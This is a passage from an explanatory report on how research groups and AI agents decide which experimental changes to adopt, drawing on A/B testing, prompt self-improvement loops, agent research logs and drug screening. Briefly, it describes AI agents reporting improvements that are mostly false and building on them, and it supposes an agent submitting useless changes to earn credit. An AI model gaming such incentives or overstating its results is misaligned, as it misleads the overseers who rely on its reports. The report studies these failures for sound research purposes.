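$$\int_{c/\sqrt{n}}^{\infty} \delta\cdot\delta^{-(\alpha+1)}\,d\delta \;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2}.$$

With a fixed number of users, the number of tests the firm can run is proportional to $1/n$, so the total gain is proportional to $n^{(\alpha-3)/2}$. If $\alpha$ is below 3, smaller tests produce a larger total gain. If $\alpha$ is above 3 and users are scarce, the firm should run a few large tests.

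In this model the average idea is slightly harmful, and the smaller the test, the more standard errors an idea needs for adoption. The firm runs many noisy tests and adopts only the outstanding results, which need little confirmation because they are so far above the noise. For a similar reason, the best script in Karim and Keon's tests hardly re-tested on real protein data, where the good candidates were far apart.

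Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail coefficient from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The coefficient was 1.15, far below 3, for the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average experiment had about 20 million users, but would have kept 75% of its value with one million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would have raised the total gain by about 18%. The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains, according to a later version of the paper quoted in a marketing newsletter post, *The inequality of A/B testing*.

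The same experiments support the opposite policy on other measures. Bing's engineers consider two measures of long-run use of the search engine more important, and the estimated coefficients for those were 4.0 and 3.8. These estimates are uncertain because the long-run measures barely move in any one test. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying the Bing results to newer products or other fields.

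The argument doesn't depend on fat tails. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted normal distributions to experiments at Netflix and still found that the firm should run many more and smaller tests, as in the first two rows of the table above. The best P-value cutoff was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In their simulations, the usual significance rule lost up to nearly 80% of the possible gain, though they used a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, which is stricter than a one-sided 5% test.

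All of these models take the supply of proposals as given. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) points out that this research mostly ignores the interests of whoever proposes and runs the experiments. An AI agent that earns credit for each accepted change could respond to a low threshold by submitting more changes that are useless, which would lower $\mu$ and so raise the threshold the group should have used.

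### Simple acceptance in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang tested light confirmation on AI systems over whole runs, in which each decision affects the next. In their main experiments, a Qwen language model receives four of its mistakes, writes four new versions of its instructions, and scores each version on a fixed set of questions. This loop runs for 20 rounds. Under simple acceptance, each round keeps the best new version if it scores higher than the current one. Below, "real gains" means gains on questions kept out of the loop.

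The conditions look bad for simple acceptance. Only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements, and the average one lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. Rewrites sometimes had very large effects, but these were mostly harmful, which is bad for a strategy that relies on occasional big gains.

In a pilot for one setting, later rewrites had a mean effect of −9.4 points, with a spread of 7.1. With 16 questions, the noise in a measured gain might be about 8 points. The Bayes threshold for accepting a rewrite would then be about 12 points, or two more correct answers, while simple acceptance requires only one. With 256 questions, the threshold would fall below one point.

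Hu and Tang compared simple acceptance with three stricter rules. A significance rule adopted a rewrite only if it passed a 5% test. A Bayes rule used values of $\mu$ and $s$ from a pilot. Select-then-confirm chose the best rewrite on half the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The table shows the average real gain, in accuracy points, over eight runs of each combination. In TREC the model classifies questions, in Banking77 it classifies messages from bank customers, and in GSM8K it solves school mathematics problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

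| Task and model size | Simple acceptance, 16 questions | Select-then-confirm, 16 questions | Bayes rule, 16 questions | 5% test, 16 questions | Simple acceptance, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

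Averaged across all the settings, none of the stricter rules beat simple acceptance. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points lower and the Bayes rule 2.1 points lower, though chance could explain both differences. The 5% test adopted only three rewrites in 32 runs.

These results are weaker evidence against confirmation than they seem. Select-then-confirm divided 16 questions between its two steps, so it confirmed each winner on only eight. In the 10,000-run example, too, a small amount of confirmation was a poor use of compute. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a loop confirmed its winners on a few hundred fresh questions. It could also have missed a modest benefit, since for the Bayes rule it had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points.

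The Bayes rule did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, it beat simple acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it adopted fewer rewrites. They suggest that the advantage disappeared in whole runs because the loop reused its questions, so later rewrites had to beat an inflated score, which made simple acceptance stricter.

The number of adopted rewrites fits this explanation. With 16 questions, simple acceptance adopted only 69 rewrites in 32 runs of 20 rounds, 19 of them harmful. Select-then-confirm adopted 31, 5 of them harmful, so it adopted 14 fewer harmful rewrites but also 24 fewer that did no harm. When Hu and Tang drew new questions every round in one setting, simple acceptance adopted twice as many rewrites but gained less (14.4 points compared with 21.3), though this was an exploratory test with only three runs of each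 kind.

The loops' own final scores were too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. A group can correct this with fairly little compute by testing only the first and last instructions on new questions. Using 64 new questions takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the 16-question loop uses in its search, and reduces the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The group then knows roughly how much the instructions improved, but not which changes were responsible.

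Using the saved compute to try more ideas doesn't always help either. Hu and Tang also studied GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts. With a limit of 1,000 evaluations, a 16-question test set allowed about ten times as many rewriting attempts as a 256-question set, but the real gain on TREC was about 19 points in both cases.

### How false wins compound

An instruction rewrite replaces the whole instruction, so a later rewrite can undo an earlier mistake. The best argument against light confirmation is that in much other research, an accepted change stays in place and influences which experiments come next, so a false win also harms the work that builds on it.

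Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined how often AI agents build on false wins, using the logs of 119 runs on 12 tasks from three benchmarks. In 91 runs, agents trained a small language model for a particular test; in 20, they improved a chip design; and in eight, they tried to beat the record in the nanoGPT speedrun. A language model identified each agent's claims and experiments, and software checked every quotation against the log.

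Two of the benchmarks log the results of individual experiments, so Shi and colleagues could check the agents' claims against those results. They counted a claimed improvement as real if it beat the best result so far in that run.

| What the agent concluded | Speedrun: real improvements | Speedrun: later experiments built on it | Chip design: real improvements | Chip design: later experiments built on it |
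|---|---|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No stated conclusion | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

The speedrun agents' conclusions had some value, since a change they called an improvement was much more likely to have helped than one they called a failure. But the agents built on nearly every claimed improvement, and most were false, so 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a false one. In chip design, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result on which the agent stated no conclusion.

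The 60% does not measure wasted compute, because a change can help without beating the run's best result, and a follow-up can work even if the change before it did nothing. The logs also contain some evidence for spending on new ideas. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. In chip design, the fourth and later attempts at an idea took 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real gain. These are correlations, and testing new ideas may be partly a result of a run going well. In 11 of 16 pairs where the same model attempted a task twice, the better run tested more new ideas late in the run, which would happen by chance about one time in ten.

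False wins do the most damage when nearly every proposal is slightly harmful and the loop tests each one afresh. Hu and Tang describe the extreme case, where every proposal is equally harmful, so $s = 0$ and $\mu < 0$. The measured differences between proposals are then pure noise, and the Bayes threshold is infinite. If simple acceptance adopts a proposal with probability $p$ each round, true performance falls by $p|\mu|$ per round on average. The log still shows a gain for every adoption, because simple acceptance adopts only proposals with a positive measured gain.

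Suppose every edit to a training script makes the loss 0.002 bits per byte worse, and an agent runs the current script and the edited one once each before deciding. With the noise floor of 0.016, it will keep about 46% of the edits. After 20 edits it will have kept about nine, and the gains it logged will total 0.16, although the script will be about 0.019 worse.

If the agent instead compared each edit with its lowest recorded loss, it would probably keep fewer than three of the 20. Hu and Tang's loops mostly stalled in this way rather than steadily declining. In their loops that used 16 questions and started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points.

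### When later work depends on a change

A web firm can often remove a feature that turns out to be useless, and the effects of its other features stay much the same. A training recipe is harder to repair, because the group may have tuned later settings around the bad edit, and removing it means testing them again. The decision rule can include this as a cost. If adopting a change costs $c$ in the same units as the gain, the group should adopt it when

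$$x > c + (c-\mu)\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

In the earlier case, the average edit makes the loss 0.002 worse. If there is no penalty for adopting an edit, a single run per edit is best, and an edit needs a measured gain of 0.008 to be adopted. A penalty of 0.005 raises that threshold to 0.033, which is stricter than a 5% test. It also makes three or four runs per edit the best choice, with about twice the total gain of single runs. So a fairly small penalty is enough to justify some repetition.

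Sudijono and colleagues calculated that, for one group of Netflix experiments, the usual 5% cutoff would be right if each adopted change cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, or if the firm weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. They consider the first condition realistic for some ideas, and note that every extra feature also makes the product more complicated, which is a hard burden to measure. Similarly, an agent that keeps dozens of useless edits makes its training script harder to work on.

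For a research group, a false win may waste compute mainly through the follow-up experiments built on it. If 84% of the group's apparent wins are false, as in the speedrun logs, and confirming one takes 16 runs, confirmation saves compute when the group would otherwise spend more than about 19 runs building on each win. This estimate assumes that follow-up work on a false win is worthless, and it ignores the real wins that confirmation would reject. A group can skip confirmation if it plans to try only one small variation and can still remove the edit later. It should confirm the edit before tuning a dozen other settings around it or training a large model with it.

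## The case for improving the screening run instead

Strict replication, pooling and light confirmation all leave the screening run unchanged. A group can instead try to make that run more informative. In the 10,000-run example, doubling the size of the real improvements nearly quadrupled the number found, and halving the noise would help as much. Halving the noise by repetition takes four times as many runs, but a better metric may do it with almost no extra compute.

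### How drug researchers screen

Drug researchers test compounds in a screening cascade, a series of steps with fewer compounds at each step and usually more work per compound. Smith, Janovick and colleagues (2020) describe a complete cascade in *Rescue of mutant gonadotropin-releasing hormone receptor function independent of cognate receptor activity*. They wanted compounds that repair a faulty hormone receptor, a protein that folds wrongly and stays inside the cell, where the hormone can't reach it.

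In the primary screen, the researchers gave each compound to cells with the faulty receptor, added the hormone 18 hours later, and measured a dye that glows when a cell releases calcium. A strong glow suggested that the receptor had reached the cell surface. They tested each compound once, at one dose, and then retested the hits.

| Step | Compounds tested | Compounds that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Primary screen, one test each | 646,275 | 4,820 (0.75%) |
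| Same test, three times each | 4,809 | 1,668 (35%) |
| Second test, which detects a different molecule | 4,809 | 812 (17%) |
| First test at a series of doses | 662 | 420 (63%) |
| Second test at a series of doses | 662 | 466 (70%) |
| First test at a series of doses, with fresh samples | 74 | 70 (95%) |

The dose-response tests, which use a series of doses, show how much of a compound produces half the maximum effect. Smith and colleagues also ran the first test on cells in which a drug had switched off the receptor. In those cells, 32 compounds still produced a glow, so they were acting on something else.

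Repeating the first test three times took about 14,400 tests, 2% as many as the primary screen, and removed two thirds of the hits. Half as many compounds passed the second test as passed the repeat. The second test's different cutoff may explain part of the gap, but some compounds probably affected the calcium reading without repairing the receptor, which more repeats of the first test would not have revealed.

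Hit rates vary a lot between screens. *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia* gives a range from 0.1% for some biochemical tests to 4% for some cell-based tests. Confirmation rates vary too. In *Cytopathic SARS-CoV-2 screening on VERO-E6 cells in a large-scale repurposing effort*, 110 of 158 hits (70%) passed a dose-response test. In *Physiologically relevant orthogonal assays for the discovery of small-molecule modulators*, 58 compounds had passed two tests that work differently, and 34 of them (59%) passed both again when retested.

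A repeat test also doesn't show why a compound is active. *Towards a systematic assessment of assay interference* covers 327,532 compounds, each put through more than 257 tests. The median compound was active in 0.4% of its tests. About 41,600 compounds were active in more than 1.8%, and 93% of those were also active in confirmatory tests. Some of these compounds may really act on many proteins, while others may interfere with the measurement, and a confirmatory test of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

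### The Z′-factor

Before a screen starts, researchers check that the test can distinguish a known active compound from no compound at all. They usually do this with the Z′-factor, which comes from Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*:

$$Z' = 1 - \frac{3(\sigma_p + \sigma_n)}{|\mu_p - \mu_n|}.$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings with the active compound, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are those without it. If the readings average 100 with the compound and 20 without it, and the standard deviations are 6 and 2, then $Z' = 1 - 24/80 = 0.7$. A perfect test would score 1. If the score is below 0, the two sets of readings overlap, and *High-throughput assays to identify archaea-targeting nitrification inhibitors* treats the test as unusable for screening.

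The ICCB-Longwood Screening Facility at Harvard calls a Z′-factor of 0.5 the absolute minimum and 0.7 to 0.9 good, and it warns that real screens rarely match the quality of the pilot. *Disruption of NOTCH signaling by a small molecule inhibitor* reports such a drop. The pilot of about 100,000 compounds had a Z′-factor of 0.74 and a hit rate of 0.16%, while the full screen of 1.78 million had a Z′-factor of 0.64 and a hit rate of 1%. Extra noise may account for part of the higher hit rate, although the two sets of compounds also differed.

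Most screening runs in machine learning would fail this check badly. If both sides are equally noisy, a Z′-factor of 0.5 requires a difference of 12 standard deviations, or 0.19 bits per byte at the noise floor that Zanolini and Le measured. A real improvement the size of the noise floor gives a Z′-factor of −5, and raising that to 0.5 would take 144 runs on each side. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the control in a drug screen is a compound with a strong effect, and many hits are weaker. But it helps explain why chemists can learn something from testing half a million compounds only once each.

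A high Z′-factor doesn't guarantee reliable hits. Smith and colleagues had a Z′-factor of 0.8, yet most of their hits failed the repeat test. With 646,275 compounds, a false-positive rate of only 0.5% produces more than 3,000 false hits. A test can also have an excellent Z′-factor but still measure the wrong thing.

### Changing the first test

*Development and Validation of a Novel Leishmania donovani Screening Cascade* (Nühs, De Rycker and colleagues, 2015) describes a first test with this problem. *Leishmania* parasites live inside human cells, where testing compounds is slow, so researchers often screen on free-living parasites first. The old test started with 250 parasites per well but could not detect fewer than about 4,400. A compound that only slowed the parasites' growth therefore gave the same reading as one that killed them.

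The new test started with 20,000 parasites and could detect as few as 190. Nühs and colleagues also set the scale's zero at the starting number of parasites, so only killing counted as an effect. They ran the new test on a library they had already screened with the old one.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 378 | 138 |
| Hits that also worked inside human cells | 83 | 67 |
| Share of hits that worked inside human cells | 22% | 49% |
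| Hits to follow up for each one that worked | 4.6 | 2.1 |

Repeating the old test would not have achieved this, because a compound that slows growth does so every time. But the new test also found 16 fewer compounds that worked inside human cells. Even after further tests at higher doses, it still missed 54 such compounds, nearly all of them weak. For a group with plenty of compounds left to try, that is probably a good trade.

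### Predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that the drug industry has put too much effort into testing more compounds and too little into choosing better tests. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though the tools had improved greatly. Automation alone had cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds to a tenth of its mid-1990s level.

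In their model, each candidate has a score in the screen and a true outcome, such as its effect in patients. Both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is the screen's predictive validity. They define it for very large samples, so it measures how well the screen's ranking would match the true one without chance errors.

One of their comparisons uses several tests in a row. A candidate passes a test if it scores in the top 10%, and it is truly good if its outcome is in the top 10%. The tests correlate as strongly with each other as with the outcome.

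| Tests in a row | Correlation | Candidates screened for each good one found | Good candidates that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 | 14% |

The single good test finds five times as many good candidates as the three mediocre ones, and a larger share of the candidates it passes are good.

Scannell and Bosley also found that raising the correlation by 0.1 often helps more than screening ten times as many candidates, though how often depends on how selective the screen already is. The next table uses their model to show what share of promoted candidates are good when 1% of all candidates are good.

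| Candidates screened for each one promoted | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.5, ten times as many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 52% | 46% |

A drug company that promotes one compound in 10,000 gains more from the better test than from the extra candidates. For a machine-learning group that promotes one candidate in ten, the extra candidates raise the share more, but they also take ten times the compute, so the group has to compare how much compute each option needs.

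The comparison is simpler for a group that keeps only its best candidate. If $\rho$ is the correlation and $s$ the standard deviation of candidates' true values, the winner among $K$ candidates is better than an average candidate by

$$\rho\,s\,\kappa_K$$

on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum from the winner's-curse formula. It rises only from 2.51 for 100 candidates to 3.24 for 1,000. Screening ten times as many candidates therefore adds 29% to the expected gain, and so does raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.65. Put another way, a screen with a correlation of 0.8 beats one with 0.6 even if it takes ten times the compute per candidate and the group can test only 100 candidates instead of 1,000.

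Scannell and Bosley suspect that predictive validity has declined because the best tests led to cures, after which research moved on to diseases with poorer tests. Their model shows that such a decline could cancel out large gains in efficiency, but it can't show that this happened. They also admit that predictive validity is hard to measure, since nobody can give a large number of untested compounds to patients.

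### What repeating a small run can't fix

In machine learning, where a small model often stands in for a large one, repeating the small run averages out seed noise but leaves the error from using a small model. If $\rho$ is the predictive validity of the small model, $s$ the spread of candidates' true gains on it, and $\sigma$ the noise of one run, the average of $r$ runs has a correlation with the outcome of

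$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/r}}.$$

The table assumes that the noise is twice the spread, as in the earlier examples of edits to a five-minute training run.

| Runs per candidate | Small model ranks candidates perfectly | Small model has a validity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The first few repeats help a lot in both columns. Going from 16 runs to 64 adds only 0.04 in the second column, and after that almost any further gain has to come from changing the proxy. The case for improving the screen therefore still allows for repeating it, but limits how many repeats are worth running.

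### How often small models pick the better dataset

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well small models predict which training data will be best for a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets and with three seeds. Across all 300 pairs of datasets, they then checked how often the dataset that gave higher accuracy at a small size also did so at the largest size, using average accuracy on ten question-answering benchmarks.

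Comparing the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the right dataset in about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the compute. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between small and large models' scores, so the dataset that looks best at the small size would on average bring about 81% of the gain from the truly best one. The proxy may be slightly better than this suggests, because the largest models' scores can also vary between seeds, by up to 2 points for some datasets, which leaves some pairs without a clear winner.

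The result depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute could predict the winning dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the largest models. Small models tended to predict well on benchmarks where the differences between datasets' scores were large relative to the noise between seeds. The Z′-factor is based on much the same comparison.

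Magnusson and colleagues improved the screen with little extra compute by scoring the same models differently. Counting correct answers discards information, because a small model can give the right answer more probability without making it the most likely one. When they scored each model on the probability it gave to the right answers, two programming benchmarks went from being almost useless for choosing data to identifying the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. For several benchmarks, including those two, 0.01% of the target compute was then enough. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, and counting correct answers tended to work better again for models close to the target size.

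They also tried to predict the best dataset with scaling laws, formulas for how performance improves as models and training data grow. Fitting one requires training models of several sizes on every dataset. None of the eight versions they tried led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute.

### Tuning the small models first

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws have a poor record at small sizes mainly because researchers don't tune small models enough. Tuning involves choosing settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and the batch size (how much text the model processes per step). At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

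They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million.

| Configurations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but predictions imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate predictions |

A group that compares two ideas on a small model with one set of settings may mostly be measuring which idea suits those settings. Repeating the runs with new seeds would not help, because the settings would stay the same. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by formula for each model size, so better tuning might have improved their predictions, but nobody has tested that.

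The extra tuning takes less compute than it seems to, because small models need so little. One run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four small sizes would take about a third as much compute as the large run, which is still a lot per idea for someone testing hundreds of ideas.

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the old question of whether transformers, the standard design for language models, should have normalisation layers before or after the main computation in each block. Researchers had needed nearly three years to settle on "before". The small experiments favoured the same answer, because models with the layers placed before were easier to tune and had lower losses at the sizes tested. Together, the experiments used slightly less compute than five runs of a 1-billion-parameter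 model.

Predictions for much larger models were less clear. When the fit allowed the two designs to have different lowest possible losses, "after" was eventually predicted to do better, but when both had the same limit, "before" stayed ahead. Estimates of that limit varied widely even between samples of 128 runs per size, so Lourie and colleagues advise against simply picking the design with the best extrapolated loss. They also restrict their method to changes in the model, because changing the training data breaks the link between loss and ability on other tasks.

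### Dividing compute across model sizes

Lourie and colleagues also worked out how many configurations to try at each size when the aim is to predict the loss at a larger one. If the group tries $M_j$ random configurations at size $j$ and keeps the best, the remaining tuning error is about

$$A_j\,M_j^{-2/\gamma_j},$$

where $A_j$ reflects how much poor settings raise the loss and $\gamma_j$ is the effective number of settings that matter. Tuning gets harder quickly as that number grows. A search that needs 14 runs when one setting matters needs 100 when two do and about 860 when three do.

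An error at one size affects the prediction more or less strongly depending on where that size lies on the fitted line. If $h_j$ is the strength of that effect and $N_j$ the compute for one run, the best number of runs is

$$M_j = \left(\frac{2\,|h_j|\,A_j}{\gamma_j\,\lambda\,N_j}\right)^{\gamma_j/(\gamma_j+2)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the total fit the budget. The exponent is a half when two settings matter and a third when one does. Runs therefore become fewer as they become more expensive, but not in full proportion, so the larger sizes generally get more of the compute.

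Their example uses four sizes, each taking four times as much compute per run as the one before, to predict the loss at the next size up. Two settings matter at the two smaller sizes, and one matters at the two larger sizes. If the budget equals about 830 of the smallest runs and poor settings are equally harmful at every size, the formula gives the following split.

| Compute for one run | Effect of an error on the prediction | Runs | Share of compute |
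|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75 | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | under 1% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 11 | 21% |
| 64 | 1 | 9 | 69% |

The second size gets a single run because an error there would barely change the prediction. The largest size gets about the same share as confirmation does in the 10,000-run example, but for a different purpose, since these runs all help predict the loss of one design. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested the rule in an experiment, and the derivation ignores seed noise, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

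### Proxy error in units of the noise floor

A proxy doesn't have to be perfect, because the full-size run is noisy too. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this noise into account when judging proxies for Meta's recommendation models, where testing one change at full size takes thousands of GPU-hours. They built proxies with less data and smaller components, measured each change's gain over the baseline at both sizes, and divided the average prediction error by the noise floor of the full-size baseline.

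They compared the proxy's raw result with a prediction from curve fitting, which uses the training curves of earlier experiments to estimate a new run's final result. The larger model makes several kinds of prediction, and the table shows three of them.

| Model and prediction | Error of the raw proxy, in noise floors | Error after curve fitting | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model, clicks | 0.87 | 0.74 | 14 |
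| Larger model, clicks (first) | 2.15 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Larger model, clicks (second) | 1.75 | 0.75 | 7 |
| Larger model, conversions | 0.95 | 0.85 | 7 |

Two full-size runs of the same configuration differ by about 1.1 noise floors on average, so an error of 0.7 noise floors is small by comparison. The proxies used 79% less compute on the larger model and 88% less on the simpler one.

These errors may make the proxies look better than they are. On the simpler model, 8 of the 14 changes had true effects no larger than the noise floor, so always predicting "no effect" would also have given small errors on those. The other six are more informative, and the proxy ranked them in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 720 tries. On the larger model, the rank correlation over all seven changes was 0.71 after curve fitting, but seven changes are too few to support a strong conclusion.

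Wesanekar and colleagues also tested six proxies on each of four public models, and the results were much less consistent. On one model, DeepFM, a proxy with fewer rows in its embedding tables (the lists of numbers that represent users and items) ranked changes almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. When they also halved the width of the tables, the correlation fell to −0.49, so the proxy tended to rank worse changes higher. On another, DCN-v2, one proxy had an error of only 0.65 noise floors but a rank correlation of 0.01. A group that uses its proxy to choose between candidates should check the ranking as well as the error.

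### Missed ideas, calibration costs and over-fitting

The main objection to relying on a small-scale screen is that some ideas work only in large models. Magnusson and colleagues often saw one dataset overtake another as models grew, although they could not always separate this from noise. Other ideas work only in small models, which may be why one from Anthropic's automated researchers showed no clear gain in production.

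A group could sensibly estimate how many good candidates its screening rejects by testing a few of the rejected ones at full size, chosen at random, but it would take many runs to get an informative estimate. If 20 rejected candidates all turned out to be useless, up to 14% of the rest could still be good at the usual 95% confidence level. In a field where only 5% of candidates are good to begin with, that result would not even show that the rejected candidates are worse than average.

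Finding a good proxy also takes compute. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 GPU-hours, far more than most groups could use to check their methods, though they released the models so that others need not repeat the work. In the method that Wesanekar and colleagues used, a group has to run every possible proxy on a set of changes whose full-size results are already known. With 13 known changes, a baseline and ten possible proxies that each use 12% of the full compute, this takes as much compute as 17 full-size runs. The group would recover that compute after screening about 19 new candidates. A large company can screen that many quickly, but a small group that changes its model every few months may never do so.

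The calibration itself can suffer from the winner's curse. Wesanekar and colleagues compared six proxies on only about ten held-out changes and found a different best proxy for each of the four public models. Some of those proxies probably ranked first partly by luck, so a careful group would check its choice on changes it had not used to make the selection.

Even a well-chosen proxy becomes less trustworthy as a group selects more heavily on it, because the winners are increasingly candidates that suit the proxy. With a validity of 0.6 and no seed noise, the best of 100 candidates will score 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy but be only 1.5 above average on the true outcome. For the best of 1,000, the
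figures are 3.2 and 1.9. Running the winner again on the same proxy would reproduce the inflated score. Scannell and Bosley make the same point with simulated tests whose results are highly repeatable but barely predict the outcome.

AI agents that see each score before choosing their next experiment can over-fit faster than this, since they can search for whatever raises the proxy score. Adding a second, different test helps, as it does in drug screening. But in Scannell and Bosley's model, a second test that correlates strongly with the first and only weakly with the true outcome can lower the share of promoted candidates that are good. A group that screens on a model with 10 million parameters would therefore probably learn little from a second screen at 12 million, and more from one with different data or a much larger model.

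## How much compute confirmation has taken in practice

Few research groups describe their experiments in enough detail to calculate a confirmation share. Most of those that do are small projects from 2026 that train language models on one or a few GPUs. Their shares range from under 10% to about 95%.

### Twelve recipes tested in stages

*Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* gives the fullest account, because it lists the compute for every stage of its test of twelve training recipes. Every stage used two machines with different GPUs.

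| Length of each run | Recipes | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 minutes | 12 | 72 | 9 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 hours | 3 | 12 | 144 |

Confirmation took 160 of the 169 GPU-hours, or 95%, although only 28 of the 100 runs were confirmatory.

The recipe with the best average at 10 minutes finished third at 12 hours. The eventual winner was fourth at 10 minutes, but it had been the best recipe in an earlier project, and a rule set in advance reserved a place for it in the next stage. Promoting only the top three would have dropped the winner by a margin of 0.00005 bits per byte.

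The winner was already the best recipe known, so the project found no improvement, but it ruled out two smaller models as replacements. The one-hour runs had already put the three finalists in their final order, so in hindsight the project could have stopped after those runs. It would have used 25 GPU-hours, 63% of them on confirmation, which is close to the calculated optimum for single-run screens.

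Nine recipes were still in contention after ten minutes. Running all of them for 12 hours would have taken 432 GPU-hours instead of 144. Nobody ran the skipped recipes for the full 12 hours, so one of them might have won.

### An earlier project with 613 runs

The winning recipe came from *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026). The first screen varied five settings at once, in 16 combinations, with each setting high in half of them and low in the other half. The estimated effect of a setting is the average of the eight runs where it was high minus the average of the eight where it was low, so its standard error is half the noise of a single run. Every run provides evidence about all five settings, which gives the screen some repetition without extra runs.

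Chavarro Polania lists the number and length of the runs in each part of the project, and together they come to about 532 GPU-hours.

| Kind of run | Runs | GPU-hours | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests, up to 10 minutes | 239 | 30 | 6% |
| Repeats, up to 10 minutes | 318 | 37 | 7% |
| 1 hour | 32 | 32 | 6% |
| 12 or 24 hours | 24 | 432 | 81% |

Confirmation took about 94% of the compute, nearly the same share as in the later project. Among runs of ten minutes or less, where confirmation meant repeating a test of the same length, it took 55%.

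The repeats changed one conclusion. In the initial runs, which lasted two minutes and used one seed, lowering the learning rate over a longer final part of training seemed to raise the loss by 0.045. In five- and ten-minute runs with five seeds per combination of settings, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The first result may have been noise, or the effect may exist only in very short runs, since the effects of the other settings also shrank as training got longer.

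The longer runs also changed which recipe ranked first. The best recipe at ten minutes was third of four after an hour, behind a larger model that then led at 12 and 24 hours on both machines. The order below first place depended on the machine. A recipe that Chavarro Polania had included as a poor control came last on one machine and second on the other.

### Karpathy's 700 experiments

Karpathy's first long run of autoresearch is much better known, but the share of its compute that went to confirmation is harder to calculate. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

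A public leaderboard ranks the larger model by how long it takes to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. In a Hacker News comment, Karpathy gave the time before a second round of autoresearch as 1.8 hours, which is about 14 GPU-hours per run. The 700 short runs would have taken about 58 GPU-hours if each used one GPU for five minutes, and eight times as much if each used the whole machine.

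| Tests on the larger model | Confirmation share if short runs used one GPU | Confirmation share if short runs used eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One run with all 20 changes | 20% | 3% |
| One run for each change | 83% | 38% |

Testing all 20 changes together takes a twentieth of the compute of testing each one separately. It can show that the set as a whole is useful, as the 11% suggests, but some of the changes may do nothing.

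### Screening on slower GPUs

The team behind SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on cloud computers, gave a coding agent 16 GPUs (13 H100s and three slightly faster H200s) and let it run autoresearch for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, and about 700 gave valid results.

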